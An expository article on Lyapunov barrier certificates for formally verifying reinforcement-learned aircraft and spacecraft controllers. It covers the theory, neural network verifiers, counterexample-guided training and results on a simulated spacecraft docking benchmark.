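# Lyapunov barrier certificates for learned aircraft and spacecraft controllers

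## What a Lyapunov barrier certificate proves

A Lyapunov barrier certificate proves that a vehicle's controller will bring it to its goal without entering a dangerous state on the way. The certificate is a function that gives every state of the vehicle a number. The number falls at every step of the flight, and every dangerous state has a number above a threshold that the flight starts below. Lyapunov functions, one of the two ideas combined in the certificate, date from the nineteenth century. Researchers have only recently applied them to neural network controllers and used neural networks as the certificates. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks for both the controller and the certificate of a simulated spacecraft that docks with another.

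Controllers of this kind come from deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, a function π that takes the vehicle's current state and returns a control action. A state x is the list of numbers that describes the vehicle at one moment. For a spacecraft moving in a plane it has four entries, two for position and two for velocity, and the action is a pair of thrusts. A second function f, the dynamics, gives the state one time step later from the current state and the action. Together they fix the whole flight:

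x′ = f(x, π(x))

Here x′ is the next state. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state x₀ produces a deterministic trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, and so on. The function f is a model of the vehicle, so a proof about f applies to the hardware only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### Safety, liveness and the limits of simulation

Engineers usually judge a policy by simulating flights from a selection of starting states. Position and velocity vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible starting states. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, pointed out that simulation can therefore never cover every behaviour and may miss the bad ones altogether. A grid with a hundred values for each of four state variables already requires 100 million flights, and it leaves the states between the grid points untested. Random sampling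 can miss rare failures. If one start in a million leads to a collision, there is about a 99% chance that 10,000 random flights will include no collision.

A proof of safety must show that the vehicle never reaches a bad state, and a proof of liveness must show that it eventually reaches a good one. Neither property implies the other. A spacecraft that shuts off its thrusters may drift safely forever without docking, and one that approaches the dock above the speed limit arrives unsafely.

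Safety and liveness also fail differently, as Mandal and colleagues explain. A finite flight that ends in a bad state violates safety, but only an infinite flight can violate liveness, because a craft that has not arrived after 2,000 steps might still arrive at step 2,001. A simulation that stops before the craft arrives therefore cannot show that liveness has failed, unless the craft has returned to exactly an earlier state and is repeating a loop.

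Many flight tasks require a controller both to reach a goal and to avoid unsafe states. A reach-while-avoid task defines this formally with three sets of states: the initial states, where a flight may begin; the goal states; and the unsafe states, which overlap neither of the other two sets. A policy solves the task if every trajectory that begins in an initial state reaches a goal state and never enters an unsafe state.

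### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The tool for proving liveness is the Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the idea in 1892. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction and must end up at rest at the bottom, and we can know this without working out its path. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, describes a Lyapunov function as a generalised energy. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Finding such a function for a system proves that the system settles at the resting point.

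A system that meets Lyapunov's conditions can still move arbitrarily far away before it settles, as Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) note in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, so meeting those conditions does not prove that the system stays safe. Safety requires a boundary that no trajectory crosses, which a barrier function supplies. Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) gave this idea the form that later work builds on. Their function B is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every initial state, and never increasing at a point where it equals zero. A trajectory therefore starts with B at or below zero, and B cannot rise above zero, so the trajectory cannot reach an unsafe state.

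Barrier functions were attractive because they do not require computing the states a system can reach. Earlier techniques for the same problem relied on reachability analysis, which meant computing a set containing every state the system could visit and checking it against the unsafe region. This set is hard to compute for nonlinear dynamics, and its errors grow as it moves forward in time.

A Lyapunov function V only falls over time, so a vehicle that starts with V below some level stays below that level. Dawson and colleagues observe that every Lyapunov function therefore contains a family of barriers. If all the initial states lie below one of these levels and all the unsafe states lie above it, the same function proves both stability and safety. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) point out in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* that a search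 for a Lyapunov function ignores the unsafe set, and that the result proves safety only if the initial states are suitably placed around the resting point. The search for a combined certificate therefore has to include the unsafe set from the start.

### The three conditions and why they suffice

Mandal and colleagues state the combined conditions for a policy that acts in discrete steps. A function V is a Lyapunov barrier certificate for a reach-while-avoid task if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that the following conditions hold.

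- Start condition: V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
- Decrease condition: V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x that lies outside the goal and has V(x) ≤ β.
- Unsafe condition: V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

V must also have a lower bound. Any function a computer evaluates in ordinary floating-point arithmetic has one.

If a flight starts in the goal, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the start condition gives V(x₀) ≤ β for its initial state x₀, and the decrease condition gives V(x₁) ≤ β − ε. This value is below α, so x₁ is safe by the unsafe condition. If x₁ is outside the goal, the decrease condition applies again, because V(x₁) is still at most β. Repeating this argument gives V(xₜ) ≤ β − tε after t steps without an earlier arrival. V cannot drop below its minimum, min V, so t is at most (β − min V)/ε, and the craft reaches the goal within that many steps. Every state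 it passes through, including the one in which it arrives, has V ≤ β < α and is therefore safe.

The argument holds for any policy π that satisfies the three inequalities, even one with millions of weights that nobody understands. It also guarantees arrival by a definite step, whereas liveness in general has no deadline. Any flight that begins with V ≤ β arrives safely, even if it does not begin in one of the initial states. States with V between β and α form a buffer. They are outside the defined unsafe set, and a flight from an initial state cannot reach them before it arrives.

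The decrease condition is stronger than Prajna and Jadbabaie's, which applied only on the boundary. The stronger condition is needed partly for liveness and partly because time is discrete. A continuous trajectory has to cross the boundary to escape, but a craft that moves in steps can jump over it, so checking only the boundary would miss the escape.

The decrease condition applies only outside the goal, so the proof covers the flight only until it first reaches the goal. A policy could satisfy all three conditions, enter the goal, leave it on the next step and then fly into an unsafe state. This hardly matters for a docking task in which capture ends the flight, but it matters a good deal for a drone that has to hover at its target. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) accordingly adds a requirement, separate from reaching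 the goal and avoiding unsafe states, that the system stay within a specified set of states after it reaches the goal.

### A worked example

Suppose a craft's state is a single number, its distance x from a target, and the policy and dynamics together change x to 0.8x at each step. The goal is x ≤ 0.5, the initial states are x ≤ 5, and the unsafe states are x ≥ 6. The simplest candidate is V(x) = x, with β = 5, α = 6 and ε = 0.1.

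The start condition holds because every initial state has x ≤ 5, and the unsafe condition holds because every unsafe state has x ≥ 6. The decrease condition holds because V falls by x − 0.8x = 0.2x in one step, which is more than 0.1 outside the goal, where x is more than 0.5. The smallest value of V is 0, so the craft reaches the goal within (5 − 0)/0.1 = 50 steps from anywhere in the starting region.

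The true figure is much lower. From the worst start, x = 5, the distance goes 5, 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on, reaching about 0.54 after ten steps and about 0.43 after eleven. The bound is loose because it uses ε as the decrease in V for every step, and ε can be no larger than the smallest decrease. V falls by 1 at x = 5 but by barely 0.1 near the goal.

A better choice of certificate removes the slack in the bound without changing the policy. Let V be the natural logarithm of x, held constant at ln 0.4 for distances below 0.4. Multiplying x by 0.8 then lowers V by ln 1.25, or about 0.22, at every step outside the goal. With β = ln 5 and α = ln 6, the bound becomes (ln 5 − ln 0.4)/ln 1.25, or about 11.3. The number of steps must be whole, so the craft reaches the goal within 11 steps.

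A failed certificate is not evidence that the controller is bad. If the craft in the original example moves to 0.9x instead of 0.8x, V(x) = x falls by 0.1x per step, which is less than the required 0.1 for distances between 0.5 and 1. At x = 0.6, for instance, the craft moves to 0.54 and V falls by only 0.06. The decrease condition fails, so the certificate proves nothing, yet the craft is still safe and arrives in at most 22 steps. Lowering ε to 0.05 makes the certificate valid, with a bound of 100 steps.

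Sometimes the controller is at fault. Suppose it moves the craft from x to 0.8x + 0.2 at each step. Starting from x = 5, the craft goes to 4.2, then 3.56, then about 3.05. It gets closer at every step, but its distance levels off towards 1, so it never reaches 0.5. This is why the decrease condition requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε at each step, rather than by any amount. No certificate exists for this controller, because a craft at x = 1 stays there and no function V can decrease at that point.

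### How a computer checks the conditions

In the example, a line of algebra settled each condition for all x. When π and V are neural networks, a neural network verifier checks the conditions instead. The verifier takes a network, a restriction on its inputs and a required property of its outputs. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the restriction but violates the property. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds for every permitted input, including those nobody has tested.

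Edwards and colleagues give a small example, the two-neuron neural network g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2. A solver finds that g is never negative for x ≥ 0. One can confirm this by hand, since the lowest value of g on that range is about 0.18, at x = 0, but nobody can do that for realistic networks.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, works. The verifier encloses each nonlinear part of the network between two straight lines. For example, a ReLU neuron, the most common kind, leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If its input z is between −1 and 1, its output lies between the lines 0 and (z + 1)/2. The verifier chains these bounds backwards through all the layers to get a linear lower bound on V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) over a box of states. If that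 bound is at least ε across the box, the verifier has proved the decrease condition for every state in it.

The bound is often too loose to decide whether the condition holds. The program then cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. In the ReLU example, a cut at zero removes the looseness because the neuron's graph is exactly a straight line on each side. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes in parallel. The result is either verified, falsified with a counterexample, or unknown because time ran out.

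The decrease condition must first be reformulated, because it applies to states with V(x) ≤ β, an irregularly shaped region, and the verifier accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues solve the same problem for Lyapunov functions by rewriting the condition as a set of alternatives. Adapting this approach to a reach-while-avoid task means proving that every state in a box around the region either has V above β, or lies in the goal, or moves to a state that is still in the box and has V lower by at least ε. The next state must stay in the box because nobody has checked V outside it.

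A certificate is useful because a verifier analyses one pass through the policy network, whereas a flight runs the policy once per step. The direct way to verify a whole flight is to unroll it by connecting one copy of the policy and dynamics to the next, for as many steps as the flight has, and then verify the resulting very large network. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of this approach, bounded model checking, which analyses k copies of a system to determine whether it can reach a bad state within k steps.

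The computation needed rises steeply with k. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and in the worst case the work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A policy with 40 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of neurons switched on and off, about a trillion. Unrolled over 50 steps, it has 2,000 neurons and up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁶⁰². Verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but not enough to make such a problem routine. Fifty steps is realistic, since the docking spacecraft needed at least that many on average. Even a successful check would cover only the steps in the unrolled network.

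A certificate reduces the question to a single step. The decrease condition contains one copy of the policy, one of the dynamics and two of V, for the states before and after the step. If V has 60 neurons, the check involves 160 neurons whether the flight lasts 50 steps or 50,000. The proof above, which is the same for every system, extends the result from one step to the whole flight, so the computer doesn't have to.

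### Training with counterexamples

The proof requires finding V. For most of the subject's history, researchers did this by hand, relying, in the judgement of Dawson and colleagues, on a good deal of intuition and luck. In the 2000s researchers automated the search for V in systems with polynomial dynamics, using an optimisation method that writes the required inequalities as sums of squares. Prajna and Jadbabaie computed their barrier functions this way. The method scales poorly to systems with many state variables, and its numerical solvers can return functions that do not quite satisfy the conditions.

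A different strategy is to guess a function, look for a state where it fails and use the failure to make a better guess. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) did this in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, using polynomial functions and an existing controller that demonstrated what to do at each failure. In 2019, Chang and colleagues replaced the polynomial with a neural network and trained the Lyapunov function and the controller together. Peruffo and colleagues applied a similar loop to neural barrier functions in 2020.

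In rough outline, training for a reach-while-avoid task starts with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning. The training program then samples states and adjusts V and π together to reduce a penalty. Each sampled initial state adds any amount by which V exceeds β. Each sampled state outside the goal where V is at most β adds any amount by which the decrease in V falls short of ε. The unsafe condition can have its own penalty, or the designer can fix V on the unsafe states by rule. A zero penalty shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, which is no better than simulation. Chang and colleagues are explicit that estimating the violations is not enough, because the conditions have to hold at every state. A verifier therefore searches for counterexamples. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains again. Mandal and colleagues also add a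 cluster of nearby states so that the networks change over a whole neighbourhood rather than only at one point. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

This procedure changes the policy along with the certificate, so it pushes the controller towards behaviour that a computer can prove safe, rather than only inspecting a finished controller. The guarantee comes entirely from the last verification, so rough training does not affect the validity of the result. The solver that Chang and colleagues used works to a small numerical tolerance and sometimes reports a state that breaks no condition, but these false alarms do no harm because each such state becomes another training sample.

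The reverse error would be serious, and faster methods of finding counterexamples can introduce it. *PolarNet* (2026), in reviewing earlier work, describes a variant that replaces an exhaustive solver with a gradient search for likely violations. This speeds up training, but failing to find a violation this way doesn't prove that none exists. Li and colleagues use gradient search as a first pass to catch easy failures with little computation, and rely on the bounding procedure for the proof.

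Peruffo and colleagues describe the loop as sound but not complete, meaning that any certificate it returns is correct but it may run forever without returning one. If a run hits its time limit, the policy may be unsafe, the certificate network may be too small, or the training may have stalled. Li and colleagues add that the loop often needs a carefully designed starting point and can produce networks that are slow to verify. They prefer certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training penalty to improve the worst case over whole boxes of states, not just the values at sampled points. On a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

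## The spacecraft docking task and what reward training achieved

Mandal and colleagues tested their certificates on a docking task from a public benchmark. Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, introduced the benchmark in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022). Reinforcement learning researchers already shared standard environments for Atari games and simple control problems, but none for aerospace, and many existing environments lacked safety constraints. The benchmark supplies simulated tasks with safety constraints, baseline policies and common performance measures. Ravaioli and colleagues offered it as a foundation for neural network verification as well as training.

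The accompanying code library, *SafeRL*, includes docking in two and three dimensions and a task in which an aircraft joins a formation. According to its documentation, training does not produce a successful policy for three-dimensional docking. The verification work described here uses the two-dimensional version.

### Chief, deputy and the equations of motion

The policy steers one spacecraft, the deputy, towards another, the chief, while both orbit the Earth close together. The coordinates are centred on the chief, with the x axis pointing away from the Earth and the y axis pointing along the chief's direction of travel. The deputy has a mass m of 12 kg, and its state consists of its position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy). The policy returns two thrusts, Fx and Fy, each between −1 and 1 newton.

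The deputy moves according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation for the relative motion of two nearby spacecraft. They give its acceleration along each axis:

ax = 3n²x + 2n·vy + Fx/m

ay = −2n·vx + Fy/m

The constant n is the rate at which the chief orbits the Earth. Its value is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes.

The term 3n²x describes a drift away from the chief's orbit. Gravity weakens with height, so a deputy above the chief drifts outward and one below it drifts towards the Earth. The second equation has no matching term in y because a deputy directly ahead of or behind the chief can share its orbit and stay in place. The terms 2n·vy and −2n·vx appear because the coordinates turn with the chief, which makes a straight path look curved. The last term in each equation is the thrust divided by the mass.

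At short range, thrust affects the deputy's motion far more than orbital mechanics does. Full thrust on one axis gives an acceleration of 1/12, or about 0.083, metres per second squared. For a deputy 10 m from the chief and moving at 0.2 m/s, that is more than 150 times the orbital terms combined. The deputy therefore moves almost as it would in empty space, and orbital mechanics adds little difficulty to the last few metres.

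The policy chooses new thrusts once a second and holds them until the next choice. Because the equations are linear, the deputy's next state is a fixed weighted sum of its current state and the thrusts. A verifier can handle that calculation easily, but the policy network and the safety rule make verification difficult.

### The docking region and the speed limit

The deputy docks by coming within 0.5 m of the chief. On the way it must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

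√(vx² + vy²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²)

The left side is the deputy's speed in metres per second, and the square root on the right is its distance from the chief in metres. The limit is about 0.51 m/s at 150 m, 0.22 m/s at 10 m and 0.20 m/s at the edge of the docking region. Framed as a reach-while-avoid task, docking has goal states inside the docking region and unsafe states above the speed limit.

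Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, explain that slowing down near the chief reduces the risk if something fails. They cite the DART spacecraft, which was meant to rendezvous with a satellite without human help in 2005 but collided with it after a series of faults.

A policy can break the limit within seconds. Full thrust along one axis adds 0.083 m/s every second, so a deputy that starts at rest 10 m away exceeds the limit after about 2.6 seconds. Since the policy acts once a second, this happens during the third full-thrust action in a row. At 150 m, the same thrust takes about 6 seconds.

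A policy that obeys it is also easy to describe. Two seconds of full thrust towards the chief bring the deputy to 0.17 m/s, and coasting at that speed, with small corrections for drift, covers 10 m in about a minute. Safe docking is clearly possible, but training may not reliably find a policy that achieves it.

### Seven networks trained by reward

The benchmark's reward depends on whether the spacecraft docks and on each change in its distance from the chief, with penalties for breaking the speed limit and using the thrusters. Before applying any verification, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on this reward with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through many updates of limited size.

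They then simulated 4,000 flights with each network. Each flight began at rest, at a random position within 10 m of the chief along each axis, and lasted at most 2,000 steps. They reported these results in 2024:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Flights that obeyed the speed limit | Flights that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
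| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Every network except the smallest docked in at least 99% of its flights. The share of safe flights ranged from 5% to 100% and did not rise steadily with network size. Widening the layers from 16 to 32 neurons made the policy less safe. Widening them to 64 made all or nearly all flights safe, but some violations returned with the largest layers. The smallest network always kept to the speed limit but rarely docked, so its perfect safety score is little evidence that it can dock safely.

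The network with 8 neurons per layer took seven times as long to dock as the one with 64, yet it broke the limit in 89% of its flights, so the unsafe policies were not simply the faster ones. An engineer could not have predicted whether a network was safe from its size, docking rate and average flight time alone.

The table gives one set of figures for each size, so it cannot separate the effect of size from luck in training. Luck alone can make a large difference. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's rewards to train three policies with the same design but different random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. In simulated flights from the same starting region, two policies were always safe and the third was safe only 76% of the time.

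A perfect score also does not rule out rare failures. After 4,000 safe flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300 at 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to flights that begin at rest within the tested area.

### What a penalty can and cannot do

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the penalty directly. They used an early version of the task with the same speed limit but a much larger docking region, 20 m in radius. The spacecraft started at rest between 100 and 150 m away. They trained ten policies with the safety penalty and ten without it, again by proximal policy optimization, and ran each one 100 times.

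Policies trained with the penalty broke the safety limits on an average of 1.1 steps per flight, fewer than two in a thousand, compared with 132 steps, about half of the total, for policies trained without it. The share of flights that docked also rose, from 47% to 68%. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with the penalty was the most effective of the arrangements they compared, some of which used safety filters.

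However, the result depended on the training algorithm. With soft actor-critic, an algorithm that puts more weight on exploring untried actions, the penalty cut violations from 375 steps per flight to 18, but almost no flights docked with or without it.

Even the best of these averages is above zero, and the reward helps explain why. In this early version, a policy earned 1 point for docking and 0.0125 points for each metre it closed, so a perfect flight from 125 m earned about 2.3 points. A policy lost 0.1 points, or about 4% of that total, for a step just above the speed limit. In a reach-while-avoid task, the same step counts as complete failure. The reward therefore gave only a weak incentive to remove the last few violations.

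A larger penalty would narrow this gap but not close it, because training still improves an average over sampled flights, and a rare violation hardly changes that average. A very large penalty can also produce a policy that avoids violations by staying away from the chief, which is roughly how the smallest network in the table behaved. Reward training is a good way to produce a policy that docks and usually behaves safely, but engineers need a separate check to establish that it always does so.

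### Redesigning the training for verification

The benchmark's original policy was hard to verify. It had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and used the tanh function, a smooth curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, also from 2024, Mandal and colleagues tried to prove that this policy makes progress towards the chief. Verification was slow, and the verifier found counterexamples in many regions of the state space.

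One counterexample starts with the deputy almost at rest at about (0.53, 0.51), which is 0.74 m from the chief and only 0.24 m outside the docking region. The policy moves the deputy steadily away from the chief and brings it back only after many steps. A simulation that records only whether the deputy docks would count this flight as a success. But the detour is a serious obstacle to a proof, because the distance to the chief rises while a Lyapunov function would have to fall. Any valid certificate for this policy would need a more complicated shape that assigns lower values to states farther along the detour.

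Mandal and colleagues responded by changing the training to produce a policy that is easier to verify. In this approach, which they call design for verification, they changed the network, its inputs, the reward and the starting positions.

They reduced each of the two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, which cut the weights between them from 65,536 to 400. They also replaced tanh with ReLU, which their verifier, Marabou, can represent exactly.

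The original policy received the deputy's speed and the current speed limit as inputs, in addition to the four state variables. Mandal and colleagues removed both because they suspected that these inputs encouraged irregular paths. The policy lost no information, since position and velocity determine both quantities. The change also simplified verification, because calculating either quantity requires a square root.

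They rewrote the reward for approaching the chief in terms of the Manhattan distance, d = |x| + |y|, which is the length of a path that runs only parallel to the axes. It matches the measure of progress they wanted to verify, and it avoids the square root in the ordinary distance. If d is the Manhattan distance before a step and d′ the distance after it, the reward for that step is

R = 2(e^(−a₁d′) − e^(−a₁d)) + 2(e^(−a₂d′) − e^(−a₂d))

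where a₁ = ln 2/5 and a₂ = ln 2/0.5. The first exponential doubles each time the deputy comes 5 m closer, and the second doubles each time it comes 0.5 m closer. Moving away gives a negative reward. Going from 10 m to 9 m earns about 0.07 points, while covering the last metre earns about 1.76, so the reward is strongest where the original policy wandered.

Finally, training flights started 5 m from the chief instead of 150 m, and the deputy had to come within 0.25 m during training instead of 0.5 m. The new reward depends on the shorter starting distance because, at 100 m, moving one metre closer earns less than a millionth of a point, which would give the controller almost no signal to learn from.

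From the starting state of the counterexample, the retrained policy flies almost straight to the chief. But Mandal and colleagues had also made the task much smaller, and in 2024 they described the return to longer starting distances as ongoing research. Because they made all the changes together, it is unclear from the comparison which of them straightened the path.

They simplified the specification as well as the policy. They replaced the circular docking region with a square with 0.7 m sides that fits inside it, so a proof that the deputy reaches the square also proves that it docks. To make the speed limit something the verifier could process, they replaced each square root with the largest of a set of straight-line measurements taken in 400 directions around the circle. They rounded the deputy's speed up and its distance down, so any state that satisfies the simplified rule also satisfies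 the true one. The speed estimate is too high by at most 0.003%, so the simplified rule restricts the policy only slightly more than the true one.

The certificates in the next section use a policy of the same size, with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme had moved from docking to inspection. In that task one or more deputy spacecraft fly around a chief spacecraft until they have observed its surface in sunlight, and later versions also require the deputies to control their rotation. Hobbs and colleagues called the verification of the docking policy state of the art, but said it also showed the limits of current methods, which can handle only systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

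Verification researchers still treat docking as a hard test. A 2025 competition for verification tools included it, and Kresse and colleagues report that no entrant certified the full starting region. They also ran the competition's policy, a tanh network, 1,000 times from 130 m away from the chief, and it obeyed the speed limit in 95.2% of runs. Four years after the benchmark appeared, a policy used in verification research still had the weakness shown in the 2024 table.

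Kresse and colleagues studied a harder version of the task. Their deputy starts 70 to 120 m from the chief along each axis, moving at up to 0.28 m/s in each direction, and must obey the speed limit between the policy's decisions as well as when it makes them. They trained controllers made of lookup tables instead of ordinary neural networks. These tables divide the state space into cells, and the controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell. They certified all three policies, but two only after a program had changed the actions in some cells. One of those two had broken no rule in simulation, but the program still had to change five cells before the policy could be certified.

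## One certificate for the docking controller

Mandal and colleagues first tried to cover a whole starting area with one policy and one certificate. They began with a policy network that had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and was trained on the redesigned reward, then added a certificate network with two hidden layers of 30. They chose these sizes by experiment, looking for the smallest networks that would train in a reasonable time.

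Each starting area has its own reach-while-avoid task. The deputy starts at rest in a square centred on the chief and extending *a* metres from it along each axis, where *a* is a whole number from 1 to 5. The goal is to enter the 0.7 m docking square at a safe speed. A state is unsafe if the deputy breaks the speed limit or is more than *a* + 1 metres from the chief along either axis. The position limit gives the verifier a bounded set of states to search, although a deputy that drifts that far is in no particular danger. When *a* is 2, the set covers positions within 3 m of the chief along each axis and speeds up to about 0.21 m/s.

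### Fixing part of the certificate by rule

An ordinary neural certificate has to learn all three conditions, which is hard for a small network. A ReLU network is continuous, so its value cannot jump at the speed limit. If V is at least α for a deputy just over the limit, it is still close to α, and so above β, for a deputy just under it. The proof therefore does not cover the deputy under the limit, even if it is about to slow down and dock. The network also has to fit the whole edge of the unsafe set, including parts that no flight comes near.

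A filtered certificate avoids this work because simple rules already describe the goal and the unsafe states. A short program first checks whether the deputy is in the goal and returns −10 if it is. Otherwise, it returns 1.2 if the state is unsafe and runs the network only for the remaining states. Mandal and colleagues set the thresholds at β = 1 and α = 1 + 10⁻⁵, and the required decrease at ε = 10⁻⁷.

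The value 1.2 is above α, so the unsafe condition holds automatically and the verifier doesn't have to check it. This saves work because the unsafe set is unbounded, since a deputy can be any distance away and moving at any speed. For the unfiltered certificates, Mandal and colleagues had to train and verify on a bounded part of the unsafe set, then check separately that no flight could get beyond it.

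Fixing V at −10 in the goal makes the decrease condition easier to learn. Suppose the deputy is about to enter the goal from a state where V is 0.6. A network with random initial weights might give the goal state a value of 1.3, so V would rise on entry and training would have to correct this. With the goal fixed at −10, V falls by 10.6.

Filtering also lets the verifier check a weaker form of the decrease condition. For every state x that is outside the goal and the unsafe set and has V(x) ≤ β, the next state x′ must meet two requirements:

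- x′ is not unsafe.
- Either x′ is in the goal, or V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε.

The original condition required V to fall by ε even on the step into the goal. The weaker condition exempts that step because it already reaches the goal. The earlier proof still works because every step either reaches the goal or lowers V by at least ε, and V cannot keep falling forever, so the flight must eventually reach the goal.

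With the filter in place, any α above 1 and up to 1.2 satisfies the unsafe condition, so its exact value hardly matters. The gap of 10⁻⁵ between the two thresholds therefore constrains only the unfiltered certificates.

### A speed limit made of straight lines

The 400 measurements that replace each square root in the speed limit rest on the fact that an arrow's shadow on a line is never longer than the arrow itself. For an arrow with components a and b, the shadow on a line at angle θ has length a cos θ + b sin θ. The longest of the 400 shadows is therefore a low estimate of the arrow's true length:

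under(a, b) = the largest value of a cos θ + b sin θ, for θ = 0°, 0.9°, 1.8° and so on

Some direction is always within 0.45° of the arrow, so the low estimate is at least cos 0.45° times the true length. Dividing the low estimate by cos 0.45° gives a high estimate, over(a, b), which is never less than the true length. Each shadow is a weighted sum of a and b, with constant sines and cosines as the weights, and Marabou can represent the largest of several such sums exactly.

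The rule for the unsafe set uses the high estimate for speed and the low one for distance:

over(vx, vy) ≥ 0.2 + 2n·under(x, y)

A few states just inside the true limit also satisfy this inequality, so they are treated as unsafe in the proof. With only 8 directions, the estimates could be wrong by 8%, which would rule out many safe states. Using 400 makes the error negligible. Symmetry reduces the extra work, because if the program uses the absolute values of a and b, the arrow always points into the same quarter of the circle and only 101 of the 400 directions are needed.

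### The two training losses

Since the filter takes care of the unsafe condition, training needs a penalty only for each of the other two. Mandal and colleagues add the two together and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the total:

O_s = the average of max(0, V(x) − β + δ₁) over the sampled initial states

O_d = 10 × the average of max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + ε + δ₂) over the sampled states that are outside the goal and the unsafe set and have V(x) ≤ β

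The start loss, O_s, penalises an initial state whose value, V, is too high. The constant δ₁ is 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the penalty is zero only when V is below β by at least that much. An initial state with V = 1.002 contributes 0.00209 to the average, and one with V = 0.9 contributes nothing.

The decrease loss, O_d, penalises a step on which V falls too little or rises. The constant δ₂ is 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁷, so ε + δ₂ is 10⁻⁴, and the training target is a decrease a thousand times larger than the one the verifier later checks. This margin matters because a network that only just meets a condition at the sampled states will probably break it somewhere between them. The factor of 10 gives more weight to the decrease condition, which is much harder to satisfy than the start condition.

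Training needs both losses. The decrease condition applies only where V is at most β, so a network could satisfy it by giving every state a value above β, and the certificate would then cover no flights. The start loss prevents this by keeping V low on the initial states, and the decrease loss then requires V to keep falling along the flights that begin there.

The filter also affects how training responds to a policy that is about to break the speed limit. If the next state is unsafe, V(x′) is 1.2, and the state x incurs a penalty of at least 0.2 before weighting, which is very large on this scale. But because 1.2 is a constant, a slight change in thrust does not change the penalty unless it makes the next state safe. Training follows slopes, and the only slope here is in V(x). The direct effect of the loss as written is therefore to raise V(x) until it passes β, which removes x from the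 region the certificate covers. The policy improves indirectly, because earlier states must now lead to states with lower values.

An unfiltered certificate needs a third loss, which penalises any sampled unsafe state whose value does not exceed α by a margin. Training then has to fit the same 30-neuron layers to three objectives instead of two.

### Training and verifying in a loop

The counterexample-guided loop outlined earlier uses these losses for training and Marabou for verification, with a limit of 12 hours. The two networks train together until the total loss is zero, so every sampled state meets its condition with the extra margin before Marabou searches for counterexamples.

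The companion paper by Mandal and colleagues adds three details. The certificate first trains alone for a short time, because a certificate with random weights would pull the policy in arbitrary directions. The loss weights counterexamples more heavily than the original training points. Finally, the program splits the state space into smaller regions of equal size and has Marabou check the same condition on each, because one large query can take unreasonably long.

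The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in response to each penalty, also drops from 0.005 in the first round to 0.0001 in later ones. Mandal and colleagues treat each later round as fine-tuning. Larger steps might remove the new counterexamples but disturb the networks where they already met the conditions.

### Results with and without the filter

For each starting area, Mandal and colleagues ran the loop five times with a filtered certificate and five times with an unfiltered one. A run succeeded if it produced a fully verified policy and certificate within 12 hours. A round is one pass through training and verification. The averages cover only successful runs.

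| Starting area | Unfiltered runs that succeeded | Filtered runs that succeeded | Average time, filtered | Average rounds, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 85 minutes | 5.6 |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 115 minutes | 4.8 |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 111 minutes | 2.5 |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |

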